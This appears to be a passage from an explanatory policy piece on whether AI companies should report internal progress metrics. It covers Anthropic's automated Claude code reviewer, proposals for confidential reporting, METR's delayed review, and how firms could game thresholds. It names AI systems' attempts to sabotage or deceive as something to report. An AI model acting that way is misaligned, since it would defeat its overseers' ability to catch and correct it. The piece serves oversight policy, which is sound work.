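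According to Winsome Marketing, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, so Anthropic added an automated Claude reviewer that catches about a third of bugs before the code goes into use. Judging whether the oversight gap has grown or shrunk would also require the number and severity of the bugs that nobody caught.

### Should companies have to report them?

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI systems to sabotage or deceive, how computing power is divided, and what share of spending goes to computing.

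One argument for making such reports compulsory is that companies now choose what outsiders see. Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong benchmark results willingly and perhaps leave out weak ones. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company could decline its requests and redact its evidence.

Another argument concerns delay. METR's public review came out 16 weeks after the July date it covered. By the time the public learned that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold, models' time horizons could have doubled again. Brinsa argues that oversight can happen only between an internal advance and its disclosure.

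One objection is that a government database of the kind of details Anthropic redacted would be a target for spies. Confidential reporting reduces the risk of publication but not of theft. Software that logs how researchers spend their day would also intrude on their privacy.

Companies may also report figures less honestly when reporting is mandatory. A company that searches hard for attempts at sabotage will find more than one that barely looks, so a rule that penalised high counts would reward companies for not looking. If a reported speedup of 2 brought new legal duties, companies would have a strong reason to prefer a method that gave 1.9. They could do this without lying, because METR's reasonable alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

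This is a good argument against writing today's thresholds into law, especially as Anthropic has reworded its own twice in 2026, but a weaker one against collecting the underlying figures. A regulator could require companies to report spending, computing use and the scores of internal models every quarter, in a fixed format, without first deciding what level is dangerous. Officials could then recalculate the rate of progress themselves whenever someone proposed a better definition, and check whether a company had changed its method just as it approached a threshold.
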